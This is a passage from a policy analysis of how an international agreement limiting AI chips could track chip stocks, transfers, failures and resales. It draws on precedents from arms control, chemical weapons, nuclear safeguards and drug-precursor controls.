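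The sum also works for the whole country. Each departure from one Party A site should match an arrival at another or an export, so transfers between the 20 sites cancel out. Party A's total can then change only when new chips arrive from factories or abroad, or when chips are exported or scrapped. A separate line for chips in transit would keep a shipment in the total during the few days when neither site counts it.

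The running count misses any chip that was never registered. New START handled this problem by starting the count with the factory notice, before the missile reached any base. A chip agreement would need a similar starting point, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring chip factories.

### Yearly data and a percentage threshold

Missiles are few enough to report one by one, but European governments chose a looser system for tanks and artillery. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in November 1990, limited tanks, armored combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. By the late 1990s its members had cut their holdings by more than 60,000 weapons and carried out almost 4,000 inspections.

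Under the treaty's *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, each state sent all the others a description of the command structure of its land and air forces every 15 December, with a list of the weapons each unit held. The figures were valid as of the following 1 January. Between exchanges, a state had to report a change only if a unit's holdings in one category had moved by 10% or more since the last yearly exchange, so a regiment with 90 tanks could gain or lose eight without a notice. Once a change reached 10%, the state had five days to send a notice with the new holdings.

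This rule would greatly reduce Party A's paperwork. A site whose stock doubles in a year grows by 10% about every 50 days. If each notice reset the baseline, the site would send about seven notices a year, and all 20 sites would send about 140 in total.

But the running count would become much less precise. In the example above, if the 2,000 chips left before the 6,000 arrived, the site would never be more than 8% away from its declared number, and Party A would send no notice. If the 6,000 arrived first, the site would briefly hold 12% more than declared, and Party A would have to send a notice. Without notices, the inspector would have to accept any count between 45,001 and 54,999 chips.

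If all 20 sites used this tolerance at once, each could hold 4,999 extra chips, or almost 100,000 across the country. Running at peak speed, one site's extra chips could reach the limit of 10^24 operations proposed by Scher and colleagues in about 28 hours. A percentage tolerance also allows the most extra chips at the largest sites, where the risk is greatest. At a site with 500,000 chips, 10% is 50,000 chips, as many as an average Party A site holds.

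A chip agreement could keep a percentage threshold for small holders and add a fixed number for large ones, with notice due when a change reaches the lower of the two. It should also count arrivals and departures separately. Otherwise, 20,000 chips could pass through a site in a year in small batches, each arrival offset by a departure, without triggering a notice.

### What a notice should cover

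New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and its forms are sized for numbers on that scale. A notice can report a change of 1 to 999 items, and notices are numbered up to 9999 each year. Party A expects to add a million H100-equivalents in a year. If every chip needed its own notice, Party A would use up the year's notice numbers in the first week of January.

Reporting by rack would take fewer notices, but still too many. Many recent AI chips arrive in racks of 72, so a million chips a year would fill about 14,000 racks, or 38 a day. Reporting by consignment would reduce the work to a level that governments have managed before. With an average of 1,000 chips per consignment, Party A would send about 1,000 arrival notices a year. The United States and Russia each sent roughly that many a year under New START, if they shared the total about equally.

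Each notice would cover a consignment, but the register should still list each chip. Suppose 1,000 chips arrive under notice 26-0412, with a file of their serial numbers attached. Three months later, the operator moves two racks, holding 144 chips, to another site. The new notice would refer to 26-0412, give a change of −144 and list the serial numbers of the chips that moved. New START's notices had a reference field for linking to an earlier notice, so the main addition would be the file of serial numbers.

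START assigned a set number of warheads to each launcher, according to the Arms Control Association, so counting launchers gave an upper limit on deployed warheads without anyone opening a missile. A chip agreement could likewise count every declared rack as full. This would be safe for a cap on total compute, since counting a half-empty rack as full overstates its owner's compute. It would work poorly for tracking transfers, because an operator could remove chips from a rack and send them elsewhere without changing the count.

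Another difference is that the armed forces that moved the missiles also reported them and answered to the government that had signed the treaty. Companies own most AI chips, so a government would have to collect the information from them before its own five-day deadline. It could require operators to report within two days, leaving three for checking. A company that already scans serial numbers at the loading dock should manage this, but a small operator with paper records might not.

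### What happened when Russia stopped reporting

Russia suspended its part in the conventional forces treaty in December 2007, during a dispute over NATO's expansion and Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova. It stopped sending the yearly data and the notices, and refused inspections. The other members continued to send Russia their data for almost four years. In November 2011 the United States and its NATO allies stopped sharing data with Russia but continued to exchange information with the remaining members. Russia completed its withdrawal in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended the treaty.

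If a Party stopped reporting, a chip agreement with many Parties could respond as in 2011, but much sooner. The verification body would continue to receive every other Party's register and would withhold that data only from the Party that had stopped. Without such a rule, Parties might stop reporting to everyone to punish one.

New START broke down in stages. In August 2022, the United States asked to resume inspections, which had been paused during the pandemic, and Russia declared all of its sites temporarily exempt. President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty, and a week later Russia stopped sending data and notices. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. It stopped providing its own six-monthly data in March and its daily notices on 1 June. It described these steps as proportionate and reversible and hoped they would persuade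 Russia to return, but Russia did not.

Both governments continued to disclose some information. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits and to give notice of missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement also requires. Shortly after the suspension, State Department official Mallory Stewart said she expected only the launch notices to continue, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 27 No. 09*. The launch agreement survived partly because it was separate from the treaty. Negotiators of a chip agreement could therefore put the most urgent notices, such as those about very large training runs, in a separate text.

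In May 2023 the United States published its own totals: 662 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,419 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers of all kinds. Russia's column showed that no data had been provided, as Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a website on the subject, noted. The treaty did not allow Washington to publish Russia's detailed data, so outside researchers had only ever seen the Russian totals. Even after it stopped sending notices, the United States published some of the same information. According to its 2025 report to Congress, it eliminated six Minuteman III missiles and the first stages of eight Trident II missiles during 2024.

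### How quickly the last data lost value

Russia's final declaration listed 540 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,549 warheads, and 759 launchers and bombers of all kinds as of 1 September 2022. The warhead limit was 1,550, so putting two or more extra warheads on a single missile would have taken Russia over it. The declared total therefore stopped being good evidence of exact compliance almost at once. Notices continued until 28 February 2023, so when reporting ended, the list of missiles was about six months more current than the warhead total.

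Older data were still useful for broader questions. In its report on 2024, the U.S. State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits. It judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it slightly at times. The United States could no longer certify compliance, because satellites cannot provide all the information that declarations and inspections did. The department also acknowledged that full reporting would have reduced the uncertainty but not removed it.

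Russia's arsenal changed slowly, so a declaration more than two years old still supported a useful estimate. Chip data would go out of date faster. If Party A stopped reporting after 1 September 2022 and its stock doubled every year, by the end of 2024 it would have five times the compute in its last register. Satellites and sales estimates could narrow the range of estimates, but the old total would be little help in estimating the current one.

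The list of serial numbers would keep more of its value. If a chip from Party A's last register turned up in another country, investigators could tell where it had been and ask how it had left. This is a good reason for the verification body to keep old registers after a Party stops reporting, and for the agreement to specify in advance who may use them.

A Party could also stop only one kind of report, as Iran did in 2021 with an IAEA rule on early design information. For a chip register, losing the notices would do more damage in the first months than losing the periodic data, because the last full count would still be recent. But after a year without full exchanges, no one could tell whether the running total still matched the actual number of chips. The verification body should therefore treat either failure as a breach and begin asking for site visits while the last full count is still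 recent enough to support a reliable total.

### The end of New START

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did too, but the two sides reached no formal agreement. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Thomas DiNanno, the U.S. under secretary of state for arms control, argued after the expiry that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate. Washington wants China to take part, and Beijing has refused to do so while its arsenal is much smaller.

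Early signs suggested that some of the contact would resume. American and Russian negotiators agreed in the United Arab Emirates that new talks should begin quickly, and their governments decided to restore military-to-military dialogue (Africanews, *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires*, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast by two arms control specialists, mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When those six months ended in August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

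Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, reported for the Russian state outlet Sputnik that Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. They repeated the older formula that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. A shared principle like this does not replace a data exchange, because it gives neither side a number to check.

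When New START expired, the last full Russian declaration was more than three years old. A chip agreement with an end date could require a final register on that date, including every serial number, and preserve the right to inspect it for some months afterwards. If the Parties then failed to agree on a successor, each would still know what the others had held on the last day. A country whose holdings grew as fast as Party A's would have 19% more than that count after 90 days, so talks on a new agreement would need to start well before the old one expired.

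## Giving notice before chips move

Under New START, each side learned of a missile's move within five days. For chips, five days can be too late, because by then an operator may have installed or lost them. With advance notice, the verification body can count the chips before they leave, ask the receiving government whether it expects them, or object to the shipment.

Governments already give advance notice of transfers of the most dangerous chemicals, nuclear material and chemicals used to make illegal drugs. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require at least 14 days' notice of any planned chip transfer, domestic or international, and its technical body would have to approve the transfer before the chips moved.

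### Who files

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires both the sending and receiving governments to notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer of Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve agents, according to the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. A state may send these chemicals only to another member, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. If only one notice arrives, the OPCW has time to find out why. Reporting an invented shipment would require both governments to lie.

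Companies have to report to their governments before the government's own deadline for giving notice. An American importer of a Schedule 1 chemical must notify BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that collects these reports, at least 45 days ahead, which leaves officials 15 days to check the details and file their own notice. Under a 14-day rule for chips, a government that wanted a week for the same work would need the company's report three weeks before shipment.

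A 1988 United Nations drug-control convention lets an importing country demand notice before shipments of precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, leave the exporting country. The exporting government files the notice on PEN Online, a platform run by the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) in Vienna, where the importing government can read it. By November 2024, 122 governments had formally asked for notices, according to INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025). Exporting governments have no duty to notify the others.

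For chips, it would be safer to make notice automatic and to have both Parties file when a shipment crosses a border. Domestic moves are harder to check. When Party A moves chips between two of its own sites, a single government collects both operators' reports. Comparing the reports could expose a dishonest operator but not a dishonest government. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets inspectors observe every transfer, including domestic ones, which would help fill this gap.

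Inspectors would need to attend only a minority of deliveries. Suppose Party A receives its million new H100-equivalents in 500 consignments of 2,000 each, and 10 of the 500 notices are false. If inspectors choose 25 consignments at random and count the chips, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one false notice. With 50 consignments, the chance is about 65%.

### What the notice contains

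Nuclear export notices focus on the goods and their final destination. Under the IAEA's *INFCIRC/207/Add.2*, an exporting state names the organization that will prepare the material, describes the material, gives its expected composition and quantity if possible, and names the receiving state and company. If a second country will process the material before sending it to a third, the notice must also include the final recipient's name.

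US rules also require details of the journey for some nuclear shipments. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, must receive the notice at least 10 days before transport begins. The notice gives contact details for the shipper, receiver and carriers, the route, the transfer points, and the estimated dates of departure, entry into each country and arrival.

A chip notice would need to describe both the goods and their whole journey. Manufacturers often make a chip in one country, build it into a server in another and install the server in a third. If the notice named only the next stop, the verification body would see what looked like unrelated short trips. The table shows what one notice for Party A might contain.

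| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Sender and receiver | A server factory in Country B; Party A's site 7 |
| Goods | 1,000 chips of one type, equal to 2,000 H100s |
| Carrier and route | By air, with one change of aircraft in Country C |
| Dates | Packing on 15 March, departure on 17 March, arrival on 20 March |
| Final destination | Site 7, with no further processing |
| Earlier filing | Party A's forecast for site 7, January to March |
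| Serial numbers | File to follow on packing day |

The factory may not know two weeks ahead which individual chips will fill an order, so it can send the serial numbers after the rest of the notice. The verification body should still receive them before the truck leaves, because otherwise an inspector cannot tell whether the chips on the truck are the ones in the notice.

The reference to an earlier forecast has a parallel in drug control. Governments estimate how much of certain precursors they legitimately need each year, and exporting countries compare planned shipments with those estimates. When shipments to several countries approached or exceeded the estimates, INCB asked their governments to explain. The comparison depends on accurate estimates, but more than 45 countries and territories have some that are over ten years old. Others gave figures far above what they actually import,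 so a diverted shipment could look normal. For chips, a quarterly forecast would keep the estimates recent. If Party A had forecast 186,000 H100-equivalents for the first quarter, the notices should add up to about 93 consignments by the end of March, and a hundredth would be a reason to ask for an explanation.

### How long before the move

Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, set out in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a state must give notice after the parties have signed the contract and normally at least two weeks before the exporter prepares the nuclear material for shipping. The IAEA can then measure the material and seal the container, which is much easier before anyone closes it. A chip rule should also count the notice period back from packing day. In the example above, a 14-day period counted from departure would end on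 17 March, two days after the factory had packed the servers.

A longer notice period means more notices are pending at any time. The average number pending is Party A's 500 notices a year multiplied by the notice period in days and divided by 365.

| Notice period | Pending notices | H100-equivalents announced but not yet moved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days, as for some US nuclear shipments | 14 | 27,000 |
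| 14 days, as in the draft for chips | 19 | 38,000 |
| 30 days, as for Schedule 1 chemicals | 41 | 82,000 |
| 45 days, as for US importers of those chemicals | 62 | 123,000 |

These are yearly averages. If Party A's stock grows at a steady percentage rate, its deliveries speed up, and the number of notices pending under the 14-day rule would rise from about 13 in January to 27 in December.

Companies know about large orders months in advance, so a 14-day notice would not delay most deliveries. The main drawback is lost flexibility. A cloud company that loses power at one site, or receives its servers early, would want to redirect a shipment within days, but a strict rule would restart the 14-day wait after each change. A better rule would let the sender change the date or route without a new wait but treat a new recipient as a new transfer.

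### Small loads and the saxitoxin exception

The chemical treaty originally required 30 days' notice before any transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical. One of these chemicals is saxitoxin, a poison that algae produce and shellfish accumulate. Laboratories need tiny amounts of it for testing. Members later dropped the 30-day wait for saxitoxin shipments of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes, but both states must still notify the OPCW by the time of the transfer. Each state's annual declaration must also list the quantity, recipient and purpose of every Schedule 1 transfer. For the small saxitoxin shipments, the United States has shortened the notice importers must give BIS from 45 days to three.

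The exception is hard to abuse because it covers a single substance, caps the quantity and limits the purpose. It removes only the waiting period, so the OPCW still receives a record of every shipment. A similar exception for chips might cover up to eight chips for repair or testing, with notice due when they leave.

Under nuclear rules, a state must give advance notice of an export only if it exceeds one effective kilogram, a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. For plutonium, one effective kilogram is an ordinary kilogram. For enriched uranium, the formula multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment, so one effective kilogram is about 625 kilograms of uranium at 4%, a typical level for reactor fuel, but only about 1.2 kilograms at 90%. The H100-equivalent similarly gives more weight to faster chips.

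An exporter could avoid any threshold by splitting a shipment. American rules on nuclear material therefore require a company to add up what it expects to receive from one country in any 90-day period and, if the total exceeds one effective kilogram, to give notice of each shipment (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). The online edition of the same rules, eCFR's *Circumstances requiring advance notification*, has a similar provision for exports. Without such a provision, a chip threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would let an exporter ship 15 a day, or 1,350 in 90 days, without notice.

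The draft by Scher and colleagues has no minimum size for transfer notices. Moving one spare server from site 3 to site 7 would require 14 days' notice and approval. If each of Party A's 20 sites sent five loads a week to other sites, each with a single server of eight chips, that would add 5,200 notices a year to the 500 for deliveries. About 219 notices would be pending at any time instead of 19, and the technical body would have to decide on about 22 of Party A's requests every working day. If each chip equals one H100, the extra loads would contain about 42,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of the number in the deliveries.

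Global trade in controlled drug precursors produces far fewer notices per country. INCB counted about 34,400 from 65 exporting countries and territories in the year to November 2024, an average of roughly 530 each. A system of that size could easily handle Party A's 500 deliveries. If the whole world moved chips as Party A does in this example, at about 15 times its scale, it would produce around 85,000 notices a year.

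A threshold helps less than one might expect. If domestic moves needed advance notice once a site had sent out more than 16 H100-equivalents in 90 days, a site in this example would reach the threshold with its second server and have to give notice for the other 63 or so that quarter. A threshold of 500 would remove nearly all the paperwork, but 20 sites could then together send out 10,000 H100-equivalents a quarter without advance notice. Running at peak speed, those chips could exceed the draft's training limit within a day.

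One alternative is a standing notice, in which each site would announce once a month the largest number of servers it expected to send to each other site, then file the serial numbers as each load left. With 240 standing notices and 500 delivery notices, Party A would have about 28 notices pending at any time. Inspectors would no longer know the exact day of each small move, but they would know the route and the maximum, and the five-day reports of departures and arrivals would still keep each site's count current. This seems a reasonable compromise unless the Parties insist on watching individual servers.

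### Notice or consent

Under the IAEA's standard agreement, inspectors may identify and measure the material and attach seals after receiving notice of a transfer, but nothing the IAEA does may delay it. Governments accept this partly because the receiving state usually has safeguards of its own, so the material moves from one monitored place to another.

In the drug system, the importing government can object to a shipment. In the year to November 2024, governments objected to 8% of notices (about 2,750 shipments), up from 5% the year before. Most objections were for administrative reasons, and governments later released most of these shipments when they found no evidence of a crime.

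The system sometimes stops dangerous shipments. In March 2025, governments used it to prevent the diversion of three tons of a chemical from which traffickers could have made an estimated 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl. The chemical had come under international control only in December 2024, according to a press release from the United Nations in Ukraine. A chip agreement would also need a quick way to add new products to its list, because chips just outside the definition of an AI chip would move without notice until the definition changed. For chemicals not yet under control, INCB runs a voluntary version, PEN Online Light. Fifteen governments had used it by November 2024, and importers objected to about 13% of the notices, a larger share than on the main platform.

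The weak point is that importing governments do not always open the notices. Since the launch of PEN Online in 2006, they have viewed about 85% of roughly 500,000 notices, according to INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025). In 2025 the platform covered more than 34,000 planned shipments, according to UN News (2026). INCB is particularly concerned about importing authorities in Africa, some of which rarely or never open the notices they receive. If a missing reply counts as permission, a trafficker can route goods through the country least likely to read its notices.

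Scher and colleagues choose prior consent, so no chips move until the technical body approves. Transfers within and between Parties carry a presumption of approval, and transfers to countries outside the agreement carry a presumption of denial. These presumptions guide the officials who decide, but a transfer must still wait for their decision, and the article on transfers sets no deadline for it.

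The draft also has a political problem. Its Executive Council begins with the United States and China as its only members, and each can veto decisions of the technical body. On a plain reading, either could block a delivery to a data center in the other country, even if the technical staff found nothing wrong. Each would have a reason to do so in a trade dispute, and each would know that the other could retaliate. A government that expected its rival to abuse the veto might refuse to sign.

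Delay would be expensive too. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a consignment of 2,000 H100s is worth around $60 million. If the chips have a useful life of four years, two weeks in a warehouse would waste about 1% of it, or $600,000. Delaying all 500 consignments for that long would cost Party A's companies about $300 million a year.

The argument for requiring consent is strongest when a mistake is permanent. Inspectors cannot follow chips into a country outside the agreement, so a notice only records the loss. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans Schedule 1 transfers to non-members, which also removes the need to judge each case. Scher and colleagues apply similar logic to chipmaking equipment. Even transfers between Parties would need the consensus of the Executive Council, because a machine can produce chips for many years, while the chips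 last only a few.

Between Parties, notice with a limited right to object would probably be enough. The shipment would go ahead on day 14 unless the verification body had objected in writing. It could object only on grounds that both sides could check, such as an undeclared receiving site, serial numbers that already appear in the register, or a total well above the forecast. If it objected as often as importers do in the drug system, it would hold up about 40 of Party A's consignments a year. Each objection would need to be settled by a deadline, perhaps within a week, so that an administrative query could not block a shipment indefinitely.

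This arrangement would still be too weak if the Parties agreed to cap each country's total compute. A delivery that took Party A over its cap would itself be a violation, so the verification body should be able to stop the shipment before it left.

### Chips in transit and proof of arrival

Under the chemical treaty, the evidence that a transfer arrived comes from the annual declarations rather than the notices. The declarations are due 90 days after the end of the year, and the OPCW can then compare what one state says it sent with what the other says it received. For a transfer in early January, that comparison might be almost 15 months away.

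The nuclear system is faster. After a shipment, both states include it in their monthly reports on changes in stock. The IAEA then pairs each reported export with a reported import, which its guidance calls transit matching. The two reports can easily be due in different months. If uranium leaves one country on 28 March and arrives in another on 5 April, the exporter's report is due by 30 April and the importer's by 30 May. The export may therefore still be unmatched in early May even though both states have followed the rules.

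Someone must remain responsible for the material throughout the journey. The IAEA's standard agreement lets the two states choose the point at which responsibility passes, but it must pass by the time the material reaches its destination. A country does not become responsible merely because the shipment crosses its territory.

Under the simplest rule for chips, the sender keeps the consignment in its register, on a line for goods in transit, until the receiver confirms arrival. When the 1,000 chips leave Country B for Party A on 17 March, for example, Country B moves them from the factory's line to its transit line and reports the departure by 22 March. They arrive at site 7 on 20 March, Party A confirms by 25 March, and Country B then deletes them from its register. Each chip appears in exactly one register, apart from a short delay at the handover. Country B has a good reason to follow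 up on a missing confirmation, because the chips count against it until Party A confirms.

If journeys take five days on average, about seven of Party A's consignments will be in transit at any time, containing roughly 14,000 H100-equivalents. If receivers use all five days allowed for reporting an arrival, about 14 consignments will be awaiting confirmation. The verification body can treat a number near 14 as normal, but if 30 are awaiting confirmation, something has gone wrong with the transport or the reporting.

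The receiver should confirm by scanning serial numbers, because a signature for a number of crates shows only that crates arrived.

### Notices with no arrival

If Party A has not confirmed the March consignment by 26 March, the verification body should ask both governments where it is. Most delays will have ordinary causes, such as a customs inspection or a canceled flight, but theft is also possible. In 2024, INCB alerted governments to the theft in the Netherlands of a tank container of acetic anhydride, a chemical used to make heroin. Under nuclear safeguards, a state that may have lost material must send a special report within 72 hours, and a similar deadline should apply to a missing consignment of chips.

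A notice for a shipment that never departs could be used to hide an undeclared one. Suppose Party A announces a domestic transfer of 2,000 H100-equivalents, postpones it and never withdraws the notice. If inspectors later find a truck full of chips on that route, the operator can produce the old notice to explain it. Notices should therefore expire, for example a week after the planned departure, and the sender should have to mark each one as completed or canceled. A Party that often lets notices expire may be careless, or it may be trying to keep them available to explain undeclared shipments.

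### Repeated emergencies

Fires, floods and attacks can force an operator to move chips without waiting 14 days. The draft allows this for safety or security reasons. The Party must tell the technical body and the Executive Council as soon as practicable, and the technical body then checks that the transfer took place as reported.

This exception is much looser than the one for saxitoxin. It has no maximum quantity, and setting one would be hard because a flood at an average Party A site might endanger all 50,000 H100-equivalents there. "As soon as practicable" is also open to dispute. A deadline for notice of 24 hours after the first truck leaves would be clearer, with a visit to both sites afterward.

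The pattern over several years would reveal more than any single emergency. If each of Party A's 20 sites had a genuine emergency once in five years, the verification body would see about four a year. Party A would need to explain twelve a year, especially if most came from one site or began shortly after inspectors had announced a visit. It would also be a bad sign if the chips never returned after the fire or flood was over.

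### Rerouting through a third country

In November 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the indictment, they got 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators disrupted two later attempts, which involved ten supercomputers containing H100s and 50 of the newer H200 chips. Prosecutors said the group used a Florida company that was named as a realtor but had never done any real-estate business.

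Four hundred A100s are equivalent to about 130 H100s, a tiny fraction of Party A's million. That is still eight times what Scher and colleagues would allow anyone to keep together outside a monitored facility, and at peak speed the chips could perform 10^24 operations in about a month and a half. They would not have triggered notice under a threshold of 500 H100-equivalents.

Requiring notices from both governments, with no minimum shipment size, would have made the scheme harder to carry out. Malaysia or Thailand would have had to name a declared site for the chips before they left the United States. If the buyer had no such site, the missing second notice would have stopped the shipment or at least raised a question. If it had one, the 400 chips would have been added to that site's count by serial number, and an inspector could have asked to see them. The company's name would also have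 stood out on a notice, since real-estate firms rarely buy hundreds of AI chips. INCB recommends a similar check on its voluntary platform, where governments can study the trading patterns of the companies in the notices.

These notices would not catch a smuggler who files none and ships the chips under a false label. To catch one, governments would have to rely on customs searches, tips from informants and location checks built into the chips. If a smuggled server were later seized, the notices would show which government should have reported its departure.

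Under the chemical treaty, a state that receives a Schedule 1 chemical may not pass it on to a third state. The same ban would be too strict for chips, because server factories have to send their products abroad. A chip agreement could instead allow onward shipment to the final destination named in the original notice and require a new notice for any other destination.

Free trade zones, where goods can wait or change hands under lighter customs rules, need particular attention. INCB's *Precursors Report 2023* describes work to make governments aware that traffickers can divert chemicals through these zones. Chips that stay in a zone longer than their notice allowed, or whose stated destination changes while they are there, should count as missing until someone has scanned their serial numbers. If Country C regularly received far more chips than its declared sites could hold, the verification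 body would have good reason to inspect its warehouses, even if every notice looked correct.

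## Recording failed, repaired, replaced and resold chips

Chips also leave their racks when they break. A technician fits a spare and shelves the faulty chip, which may later go back to the maker, into a less demanding machine, to a second-hand buyer or to a scrapyard. If nobody records the swap, the site's total stays correct, but the register lists the removed chip and omits its replacement. A government could also exploit this by declaring working chips broken and using them elsewhere.

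### What counts as a failure

Many failures interrupt work without making the chip unusable. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from faults during AI training, separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that require a reset, a repair or a new part. For example, a memory error can stop a program but leave the chip usable, apart from the faulty part of its memory. Across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of 256 chips, it resolved 73%.

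Recent chips can also work around some faults. When a row of memory fails in an Nvidia A100 or H100, the chip replaces it with a spare row. The repair fails only when that part of the memory has no spare rows left. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 Nvidia chips. Delta's engineers replace chips that repeatedly report failed repairs, so retiring a chip is partly a matter of judgment.

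Operators also take hardware out of use because it has become slow. Lablup, a South Korean company that makes software for running AI clusters, followed 504 Nvidia B200 chips for 55 days. Its *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures, ten of which produced an error code. The prescribed fix was a reset or reboot for eight of the codes and a software restart for the other two, never a new chip. Some servers that operators repeatedly left out of training jobs still worked, but too slowly to keep up with the rest.

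A register doesn't need to record resets, reboots or idle servers, because the chips stay in place. An entry needs to change only when a chip physically leaves its server.

### How often operators replace chips

Most public studies count interruptions to training, which are easier to measure than replacements. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 model covered 16,384 H100s over 54 days. Of 419 unplanned interruptions, 148 came from faulty chips and 72 from their memory. Tom's Hardware extrapolated these 220 interruptions to an annual failure rate of about 9% of the chips.

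More recent figures from a larger cluster are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a job using about 32,000 chips. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, and faults in the chips' memory and computing circuits caused about 32%. If each server holds eight chips, that is about 3.3 such chip faults per 100 chips a year. Part of the improvement came from finding malfunctioning chips early and isolating them.

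Other evidence points to a similar range. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM finding that hardware fails at a rate of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If the rate counts eight-chip servers with one bad chip each, 3–7.5% of chips fail a year. In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, Nvidia engineers Hoffman and Smith (2026) warn that above 10,000 chips even a 0.01% failure rate guarantees daily failures. If that is a daily rate, about 3.7% of chips fail a year.

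Only some of these failures lead to a replacement. If restarting fixed between 22.7% and 73% of the failures in Meta's 9% annual rate, between 2.5% and 7% of the chips would need more than a restart each year, and a reset would be enough for some of those. It is therefore reasonable to assume that Party A replaces 5% of its chips a year, though that may be a little high.

The agreement shouldn't specify a 5% rate, because rates vary with the type and age of the hardware. *Leto* cites a production study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as A100s, possibly because H100s have more memory. Chips failed much more often in Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019, than in modern clusters. *GATE* (2025), a paper on the economics of AI automation, reports that Titan's 18,688 chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before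 failing, and uses a failure rate of about 30% a year. Replacement chips installed in 2017 often lasted more than three years.

Warranty costs are a poor substitute for these counts. AMD's warranty claims rose from 0.43% of product sales in 2024 to 0.69% in 2025, according to Warranty Week (2026), but these percentages measure money and are little help in estimating how many AI chips were returned.

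### How long chips stay in use

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call depreciation. An analysis published by SiliconANGLE describes six years as the emerging standard among large cloud companies. Longer periods raise reported profits, by about $7 billion a year in its example, so critics suspect that companies choose them for that reason. Late in 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's position depended on whether the best chips last three years, four, five or longer, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025).

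The claim that chips last only one to three years under heavy use has weak support. Tom's Hardware attributed it to an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traced the quotation to a social media post by an anonymous investor. It also cited the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100s, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2020.

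The dispute matters for a register because chip lifetime determines how many old chips leave service. If Party A's stock has doubled every year and it bought a million H100-equivalents this year, it bought an eighth as much three years ago (125,000) and a sixty-fourth as much six years ago (about 15,600). Party A would therefore retire eight times as much capacity this year if its chips lasted three years as it would if they lasted six. Even with six-year lifetimes, the number of retired chips could be large, since 15,600 H100-equivalents would be about 49,000 A100s at 0.32 H100-equivalents each.

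Retired chips are often moved to lighter work. SiliconANGLE's analysts expect operators to pass older chips down from training to running finished models and then to internal tasks, extending their life two- or threefold. The register needs no change when this happens within one site, but the rules for transfers apply when the chips go to another site or owner.

The second-hand market is much harder to track. Fortune (2025) reported on networks that link unused chips in homes, universities, offices and cryptocurrency-mining servers. It quoted a note from Yardeni Research, whose analysts could not tell how many chips these networks contained.

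Selling old chips in small lots could also remove them from the declarations entirely. The 16-H100 limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues applies to memory as well as computing capacity, and 32 A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory each are just within it. Party A could sell its 49,000 old A100s to about 1,500 buyers, none of whom would have to declare them, and one customer could later buy them all back through agents. Under the draft, governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales, but its commentary does not go as far as proposing a register of every loose chip. It would be safer to keep the serial number and buyer's name on file for every registered chip that is sold, whatever the size of the lot.

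Independent repair shops create a similar gap. Owners of smuggled chips cannot easily send them back to the maker, so they need other repairers. Reuters reported in 2025 on small Chinese firms that repair Nvidia chips banned from export to China. Repair shops buy broken chips for parts and sell working ones, so an inspector who found a chip at a shop would need to know which register it came from. Because a repairer can move a processor to a different circuit board, the register should record an identifier for the processor as well as the number on the board.

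### Reporting 137 replacements a day

If Party A replaces 5% of its million chips in a year, it replaces 50,000, or about 137 a day. Each replacement requires one removal and one addition in the register. Because the stock doubles over the year, the true number would be closer to 72,000, but the smaller figure is enough to compare three possible rules. The table assumes that each chip equals one H100 and that Party A renews its full register every 90 days.

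| Rule | Filings a year | Longest wait before a replacement is reported | Unreported replacements at the worst moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notice per replacement, within five days | 50,000 | 5 days | about 700 |
| One file per site each month, due five days after the month ends | 240 | 36 days | about 4,900 |
| Site total only, with serial numbers every 90 days | none beyond the regular registers | 90 days | about 12,300 |

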